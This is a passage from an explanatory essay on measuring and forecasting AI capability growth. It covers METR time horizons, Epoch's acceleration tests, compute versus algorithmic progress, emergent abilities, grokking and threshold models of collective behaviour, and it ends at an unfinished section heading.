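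Estimates of AI time horizons usually assume that each tenfold increase in the time people need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 reached 40 minutes (figures collected in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Each doubling since then has probably taken a larger gain in ability.

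*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that nobody knows whether one point on any scale of AI capability is always the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. Whether progress is "linear" or "exponential" may therefore depend on the scale, much as Claasen argued about memory chips. Lewis is right that this rules out any claim about the true shape of capability growth. But researchers can still ask whether growth on a given scale sped up, and when agents will manage a task of a given length.

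### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether four measures of AI capability had accelerated, using data mostly from 2023 onward. The measures were ECI; the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon; an index of several mathematics benchmarks; and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

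| Curve | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Straight line with at most one bend | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises at a speed that depends on the fitted power |
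| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | Rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a rigid one, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, which for ECI meant those released by June 2024, and measured the error on the models that followed. Then it added the next model and fitted the curves again, repeating this to the end of the data. The main score was the average error over the next six months. Epoch AI also left out data points to see whether a different curve would come first. It repeated everything with four versions of the data, and the conclusions held in all four. One version included only models that had set a record, and another included only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

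Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. On those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others, so their time horizon doubled in a third to half the time.

Epoch AI chose the groups after it was clear that reasoning models mattered, which a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known. The separate lines therefore describe what happened better than they show that anyone could have predicted it. The cause of the difference is also unclear, because companies began giving models more computation when answering at about the same time as they made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A separate Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 on ECI and October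 2024 on METR's measure. The ECI date is months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, but both dates are approximate because there were so few models.

A single straight line made the best predictions on WeirdML. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI offers this as one possible reason for the difference. Another is that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

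#### Why the growth law is still unknown

Several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines, because different curves can fit the same scores. For example, each curve in this table passes exactly through made-up scores of 0, 10 and 25 in three successive years.

| Curve | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two straight lines | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
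| Quadratic | 0 | 10 | 25 | 45 | 70 | 100 |
| Exponential | 0 | 10 | 25 | 47.5 | 81 | 132 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 |

The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite in year 6, but a year after the last data point, the lowest and highest predictions are only 10 points apart. Real scores are noisy enough to hide much of that difference. Gemini 3 Pro's ECI score of 154, for example, has a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The same data can therefore support forecasts of both steady progress and runaway growth, and a forecaster has to choose between them on other grounds.

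One such reason is that the time horizon must eventually grow superexponentially if AI reaches human level, since an AI that could do any task a person can would have an infinite horizon. METR (2026) considers this a good argument, but says there is little data on how strong the effect will be. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes the mechanism many people expect. An AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader replied that human careers don't work like this, since a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to lead a project lasting years. If long projects keep requiring new skills, the doubling time need not shrink.

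### METR's doubling times

METR's estimates of the doubling time have become shorter as it has added newer models. The first row below is from its original paper, and the others are from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January.

| Published | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | from 2019 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
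| January 2026 | from 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | from 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Some of the large change in the last row came from switching to a new set of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time for models from 2024 onward was 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. Two reasonable sets of tasks therefore give quite different annual growth rates, although both rates are well above the long-run trend.

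In other respects the doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. METR counts only successful human attempts, and for some tasks it estimates the human time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The check could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, in which case the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the true doubling time would differ from the measured one.

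#### Trouble at the top of the scale

To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. By early 2026 it had too few of the harder ones. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In its February progress report, METR called even the larger set of tasks "nearly saturated". In May it added Anthropic's Mythos preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

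METR's formula shows how a few tasks can have such a large effect. Suppose β is 0.8 and an agent completes six of ten 16-hour tasks. Its estimated horizon is 16 × (0.6/0.4)^(1/0.8), or about 27 hours. If it completes eight, the estimate more than triples, to about 91 hours. A real estimate draws on all the tasks, but if a model nearly always completes the shorter ones, they provide little evidence of where it will start to fail.

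Adding longer tasks is an obvious solution, but timing several experts on a project that lasts weeks is expensive. It is also unclear what such a task should look like. All of METR's earlier tasks were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves colleagues. METR pointed out in January that a three-year horizon could mean doing a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or doing it alone.

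By November METR was describing measurement as a growing problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities are improving fast and that the improvement is becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks in the update. METR estimates that some would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. The update still found exponential improvement in some capabilities, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

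### Slowdown claims in 2024 and 2025

By late 2024 many people were saying that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection, had hit a wall. Making this stage larger had driven most of the earlier progress. Todd calls the timing ironic because ECI had begun to rise faster that same year. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath problems, compared with a previous best of about 2%.

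People who predicted that progress would stall may still have been right about pretraining. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl found in October 2025 that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. Anyone who expected AI as a whole to slow down wrongly assumed that companies had no other way to improve their models.

Pessimism returned in the second half of 2025. 80,000 Hours describes a popular story that GPT-5, released that August, was a massive failure and that progress had more or less stopped. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4, released only a month earlier. At 80% success, the record had risen from 20 minutes to 25. These gains were small, but companies were releasing models so often that small gains could still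 add up to a fast trend. GPT-5 was in the middle of ECI's faster trend, and its horizon was more than 30 times GPT-4's.

Some better-informed people had also lowered their expectations. They had hoped that training on mathematics and code would make models better at everything, including messy jobs such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from longer thinking time, which companies could not keep increasing at the same rate without many more chips. Over 2025, the forecast date for strong artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

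tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted GPT-5's results on the online forum LessWrong, and one reader saw them as strong evidence against *AI 2027*. That scenario's curve had the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's. The reader was right about the date, since the best result was still only 3.1 hours in May 2026. But going from 25 minutes to 3.1 hours in nine months means doubling about every three months. Anyone who concluded from GPT-5 that progress was slowing was wrong.

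In the spring of 2026, the discussion turned to acceleration. On Anthropic's internal version of ECI, Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two months. Todd thought that Anthropic had probably been catching up, or had used an unusually large amount of training compute. As a test, he suggested that Mythos should have an 80% horizon of about six hours if the acceleration was real. METR measured 3.1 hours, which was about double the previous record but well short of six.

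### Compute and algorithms

Effective compute grows through larger training runs and more efficient software. Epoch AI separates the two by combining the trend in capability with estimates of each model's training compute.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so each factor's share of progress is calculated with logarithms. In the figures Astral Codex Ten used to explain why "Biological Anchors" failed, software efficiency tripled every year and effective compute grew 10.7-fold, so software's share was ln 3/ln 10.7, or 46%. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate software progress at about sixfold a year. If training compute grows at the same rate as before, about 3.6-fold a year, software's share rises to 58%.

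Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives software an even larger role, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

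If outsiders have overestimated the growth in training compute, they have underestimated software's contribution. For example, if effective compute grew 21-fold a year but training compute only doubled, software's share would be 77%. Overestimating every model's training compute by the same proportion would make no difference, though, because the growth rate would stay the same. Kaplan has access to figures that outsiders lack, and Bengio and colleagues' finding about training runs points the same way. Software has probably contributed more than half of recent progress, but how much more is uncertain.

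"Algorithmic progress" can also include gains that require a lot of computation. Letting a model think for longer requires no additional training, so an analysis that counts only training compute will classify the improvement as software, even though it makes each run more expensive. According to 80,000 Hours, some agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human engineer. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes many of the recent gains to tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code. Researchers also need computation to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

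80,000 Hours suggests how these separate sources of progress could add up to a fairly steady trend. Companies first scaled up pretraining, then trained models on human feedback, and later turned to reasoning and longer thinking time. Each method yielded less as they scaled it up, but they always had another to move on to. On this account, steady progress depends on researchers continuing to find new methods, and on inputs that can't grow at the present rate for long. By about 2032, AI would be using so much of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff that it could no longer expand by taking them from other industries.

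### Tasks that are hard to check

The measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, which also makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning. *How to game the METR plot* argues that companies train models on the same kinds of tasks METR uses, and that when the critique appeared, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely require managing limited resources and seldom penalize mistakes. A rising time horizon might therefore be weak evidence of how well models do ordinary work.

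METR's own results support part of this objection. Its original paper, first titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that agents did much worse on messier tasks. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that real research work is much harder for AI than the benchmarks and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, for OpenAI's own researchers, agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

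Applying METR's formula to these four numbers, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a rough estimate of the 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. In May, Mythos's horizon on METR's tasks was already at or beyond the 16-hour limit of reliable measurement. If usefulness is judged by the length of task that agents can handle, METR's benchmark greatly exaggerates how useful they are for research.

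The usual reply is that the exaggeration affects the level, not the trend. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons differed widely. The estimate for OpenAI partly supports this, with the horizon rising from 50 minutes to two and a quarter hours in seven months, or doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's recent figures but faster than its original trend. At 80% success, however, the same calculation gives a rise only from about 13 minutes to 16. This estimate is weak because it is far below the task lengths in the data, but Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmarks would suggest. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some progress.

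AI models have improved somewhat on open-ended tasks, but there is no reliable estimate of how fast. METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two ratings aren't enough to tell whether progress was linear or exponential, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

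## Sudden gains during training

The Epoch Capabilities Index averages over dozens of benchmarks, so it can rise smoothly even if individual abilities appear suddenly. Researchers check for sudden gains by comparing models of different sizes, or by testing one model repeatedly while it trains.

### Scaling laws

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives that token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11.

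Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls predictably as developers increase the computation, the text or the number of parameters, which are the model's internal numbers. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the basic law, which has this form:

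L = L∞ + A/C^α

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, text or parameters, L∞ is a floor that the loss can't go below, and A is a constant. The exponent α is usually small. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured an α of 0.083 for parameters in Pythia, a family of openly available models. With that exponent and a floor of zero, a model ten times larger has about 17% less loss, and halving the loss requires a model more than 4,000 times larger.

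The law is empirical and has exceptions. The largest of the seven Pythia models in that measurement didn't fit the curve. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that the law appears in small models only after careful tuning of the training settings. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

### Emergent abilities

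A steady fall in loss doesn't guarantee steady gains on particular tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

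| Ability | Model | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answer questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

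GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test, and its developers mistakenly suspected that its basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about eight times the computation.

Some ways of using a model also help only if it was trained with enough computation. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers only if training had taken around 10^23 operations or more. A model's abilities can therefore improve suddenly without any new training, once somebody finds the right way to prompt it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people outside the laboratory could discover such a technique for a model already in wide use.

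The evidence for sharp thresholds was weak, though, because the two GPT-3 rows come from models whose training computation differed more than 13-fold. Scores on the longer sums could have climbed gradually between those two sizes.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed many of the jumps to how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts. If errors in different digits are independent, the model scores p^5 on average.

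| Accuracy per digit | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong digits | Loss per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 | 0.11 |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount in each row, while the share of fully correct answers rises by 5 points at first and by 26 at the end. The same compounding makes long tasks suddenly feasible. A small test makes the gain look even more sudden. A model that gets 3% of answers right has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 20 questions, which would make it look unable to do the task at all.

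Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they scored the same answers by how many digits needed correcting, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they used many more questions, even the smallest model beat chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the right option most likely.

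A later benchmark of reasoning in Korean shows the same effect at a larger scale. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models. Those trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 operations scored near zero, and scores rose suddenly above that level. A straight line fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' performance on every intermediate step but not on the final step, a simple division, probably because errors had accumulated by then.

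Wei and colleagues had already reported that on six of their tasks, loss improved while the ordinary scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that the improvement in loss didn't make it possible to predict when the scores would rise. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters in practice. For example, a bookkeeper has little use for a total with one wrong digit.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

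How a test is scored doesn't explain every sudden gain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were two sets of school and professional exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters scored about the same when they had the same loss.

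On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues used the probability of the right answer instead of all-or-nothing marks. It also remained under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives each of them 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models' Brier scores improved before the threshold, but got no better than 0.75. A model can improve this much by becoming less confident in its wrong guesses, without learning any answers.

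That weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' arguments, which used smooth Brier scores as evidence that jumps in Google's LaMDA models were artefacts. However, Du and colleagues found that scores began to climb gradually, rather than jumping, once loss fell below 2.2. That threshold is specific to their training text and set of tokens. A developer who knows the threshold for an ability can use scaling laws to estimate when a model will reach it, but the threshold is usually unknown until some model has passed it.

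Some of the critics later found that their own remedy does not always work. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied 12 multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On one of them, a science exam, the log-probability of the right answer tracked training computation closely for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other listed options, that share fell to about 40%, and using the Brier score did not raise it.

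Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but also raises the probability of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the right answer has improved, but it now chooses the wrong one.

Irregular results are common. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. The rest showed five other patterns, including sudden jumps, scores that got worse with scale, and scores with no trend. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one research group's experiments but improved steadily in another's. Irregular scaling on a task therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the task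 has a threshold.

### Variation between training runs

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, although the result depends partly on a random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and usually the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The probability that a model succeeded rose gradually with its size.

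Suppose the chance that a training run produces a model with some ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might well see two failures followed by three successes, and conclude that the ability emerges at the third size. Another laboratory could find the jump at the second or fourth. Averaged over hundreds of runs at each size, the success rate would rise steadily.

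The two groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues scored the models by loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. They also found a real threshold, because no model with fewer than three layers succeeded. A typical run succeeded only at a much larger size, so a study that trained one model per size would have put the threshold too high.

Training large models hundreds of times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layer in 80 random ways, and continued training each version on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored near zero. At 10% they split into a low-scoring group and a higher-scoring one, and above 20% all of them scored about as well as guessing or better. The low-scoring models were failing to give their answers in multiple-choice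 form. Some apparent jumps in knowledge may therefore come from models learning to follow the exam's format.

Abilities can also appear at random times within a training run. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes Pythia models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and reports that training was largely stable across seeds. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for single abilities in these models, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. All the models with 160 million parameters or more did, but at different points in training, and larger models learned earlier on average. When a model learned the ability, its probability of giving the right answer rose sharply between two copies saved 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

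They traced these jumps to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. When the researchers took the patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy saved just after a jump and imposed them on the copy saved just before it, the earlier copy could do the task. This is good evidence that learning the patterns was the missing step, though the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters.

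The random timing limits what loss can predict. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if their loss is equal. That may be accurate for benchmark scores. But if training is largely stable across seeds while a single ability appears early in one run and late in another, loss can only roughly predict when that ability will appear.

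### Grokking

The most dramatic jumps occur in tiny networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of all possible problems in division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do after 12 on a clock. The network memorised these almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but it did very poorly on the other half until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to master them. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking". The improvement looks more sudden than it was because their chart has a logarithmic time axis, which squeezes the last 900,000 steps into a narrow strip.

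*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside such a network. The network it studied was trained on 30% of the possible sums in addition modulo 113, and generalised to the rest after around 10,000 passes through the training sums. It had learned to represent each number as a rotation around a circle and to add numbers by combining the rotations, much as a person can add hours by turning the hand of a clock.

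Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how far the network had developed it at any earlier point in training. They tested the network with only the rotation mechanism left in place, and again with that mechanism removed. Both measures changed continuously well before the jump in performance on new sums. The network first memorised the training examples, then gradually built the mechanism alongside what it had memorised. Finally, a training rule that penalises large internal numbers removed the memorised material. Performance on new sums rose suddenly in this last phase, after the network had learned the general method.

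Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. But grokking is an imperfect model of large language models, which are usually trained on too much text to memorise it all before they generalise. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a closer parallel. Its networks were trained on each example only once and did badly on old and new examples alike while useful internal features built up, then suddenly mastered the task.

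### Predicting a jump

Nanda and colleagues could not have used their measures as forecasts, because they needed the finished network to know what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that researchers usually work this way, studying the completed mechanism before going back to earlier copies of the model.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when an ability would appear. They gave extra training on a task to models that still did no better than chance at it, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without any. In some cases this correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times the computation would have it. Training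 computation grew about 3.6-fold a year up to 2025, so a fourfold increase gives roughly a year's warning.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when individual training runs would produce induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has occurred before and copy what came next. Induction depends on a simpler component, an attention head that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, and used the formation of this head as a warning sign. The head formed a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the run. Training loss was equally good at ranking the models by when induction would appear, but it gave only 50 steps' notice, by which time the jump had practically begun.

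Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new models. The predicted interval contained the actual time in all 10 runs with a different model width and less repetition in the data, and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The alarm went off in all 10 runs in which the model could not learn induction. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early behavioural sign. Halving the learning rate or the amount of data per step also more than doubled the delay between alarm and ability, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one.

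These are real forecasts, but only of an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. A developer worried about an ability that no model has yet shown wouldn't know which component to watch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are now and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them more predictable.

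### Many jumps and a smooth average

Michaud and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile abrupt abilities with smooth scaling laws. They assume that a model learns separate skills, each all at once, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the removable loss left after n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, which is a power law. With α = 1, about 6% of the removable loss is left after 10 skills and 0.6% after 100. Each new skill lowers the loss abruptly, but the later drops are too small to notice in the total loss.

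They demonstrated this with an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a string was odd or even, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. Networks learned the individual subtasks abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. On real text, loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. That could mean that most predictions draw on many skills, or that the skills themselves develop gradually.

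*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites another study, by Kangaslahti and colleagues, that measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden by the smooth average. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) similarly reports that Owen could predict the overall BIG-Bench score from the amount of computation, but not the scores on individual tasks.

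A sudden new ability is therefore weak evidence that overall progress is about to accelerate. If models gain ten abilities of equal weight every year, their average performance rises by the same amount each year, however abruptly each ability arrives. It would rise faster only if abilities began arriving more often or many arrived together. The latter is possible, since four of Du and colleagues' tests had the same threshold, but those four were two pairs of similar tests. A smooth average doesn't rule out acceleration either, because progress can speed up gradually. The ability to do AI research would be a special case, because it could make other abilities arrive more often, whether it appeared suddenly or over several years.

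## Tipping points in groups and societies

Groups of people can also change abruptly after a long period when little seems to happen. Sociologists and economists have argued since the 1970s that this happens when each person's choice depends on how many others have already made it. For example, few workers want to be the first to strike, but joining is safer once enough others have walked out, and each new striker makes it easier for the next. In such groups, change is slow until a critical share of people, called the adoption threshold, have joined, and fast after that.

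### Granovetter's riot

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) contains the best-known model of this process, which describes how a riot could spread among 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts the riot alone by breaking a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

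If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A tiny difference in one person can therefore decide what everyone does, so the outcome is a poor guide to what the people in a group are like. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

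Evenly spaced thresholds are unrealistic, but the same thing can happen when most thresholds cluster around an average. If r is the share of the crowd now rioting, the share in the next round is F(r), the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The table applies this rule to two large crowds with bell-shaped distributions of thresholds. Both have an average threshold of 25%. They differ only in the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread.

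| Round | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rioting, standard deviation 12 | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Rioting, standard deviation 13 | 3% | 4% | 7% | 10% | 16% | 23% | 45% | 94% | 100% |

Rioting never spreads past about 4% of the first crowd. In the second, it takes eight rounds to reach 16% and only four more to include everybody. After two rounds, an observer could hardly have told the two crowds apart. Granovetter found that the final number of rioters jumps from about 6 in 100 to nearly all of them at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

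Chance can have the same effect as a difference in thresholds. Suppose a city's residents have evenly spread thresholds, and crowds of 100 form at random. A crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody willing to start a riot, and a 14% chance of containing one such person but nobody willing to be second. So about half of crowds will produce one rioter or none, while others from the same city produce large riots.

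Real people don't follow exact thresholds, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that this can make groups more predictable. They simulated crowds of 100 near Granovetter's dividing line. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed to. When people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time, almost every crowd reached full participation within 25 rounds, because someone who joined too early could fill a gap in the thresholds that would have stopped participation from spreading. Crowds of 1,000 took 10 rounds, while groups of 10 remained unpredictable.

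Granovetter's point about a single person therefore applies best to small groups and short periods. But some simulated crowds had so few instigators that they would reliably have stayed quiet if everyone had followed exact thresholds. A little randomness sometimes set these crowds off, which made them harder to predict.

### Schelling's critical mass

Granovetter took the idea of a threshold from Thomas Schelling, an economist who had used it to study segregation. In Schelling's model, people accept neighbours from another ethnic group up to some share, and move away if it rises further. Each departure can push the share past someone else's limit. So a neighbourhood can end up with little or no ethnic mix even though its residents would have tolerated some.

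Schelling applied similar reasoning to much smaller matters. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists seminars, volleyball games, jaywalking and applause among the examples, and gives as the main finding that one group can have several stable outcomes. For example, the same people may fill a weekly seminar or stay away, depending on whether they expect it to be full or empty.

The critical mass is the boundary between two such outcomes. In the table's first crowd, the riot settles at 4%. If outside agitators pushed the share of rioters above about 9%, it would keep growing until nearly everyone had joined. If the share stayed below that, the extra rioters would leave once the agitators stopped.

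### Revolutions that nobody expected

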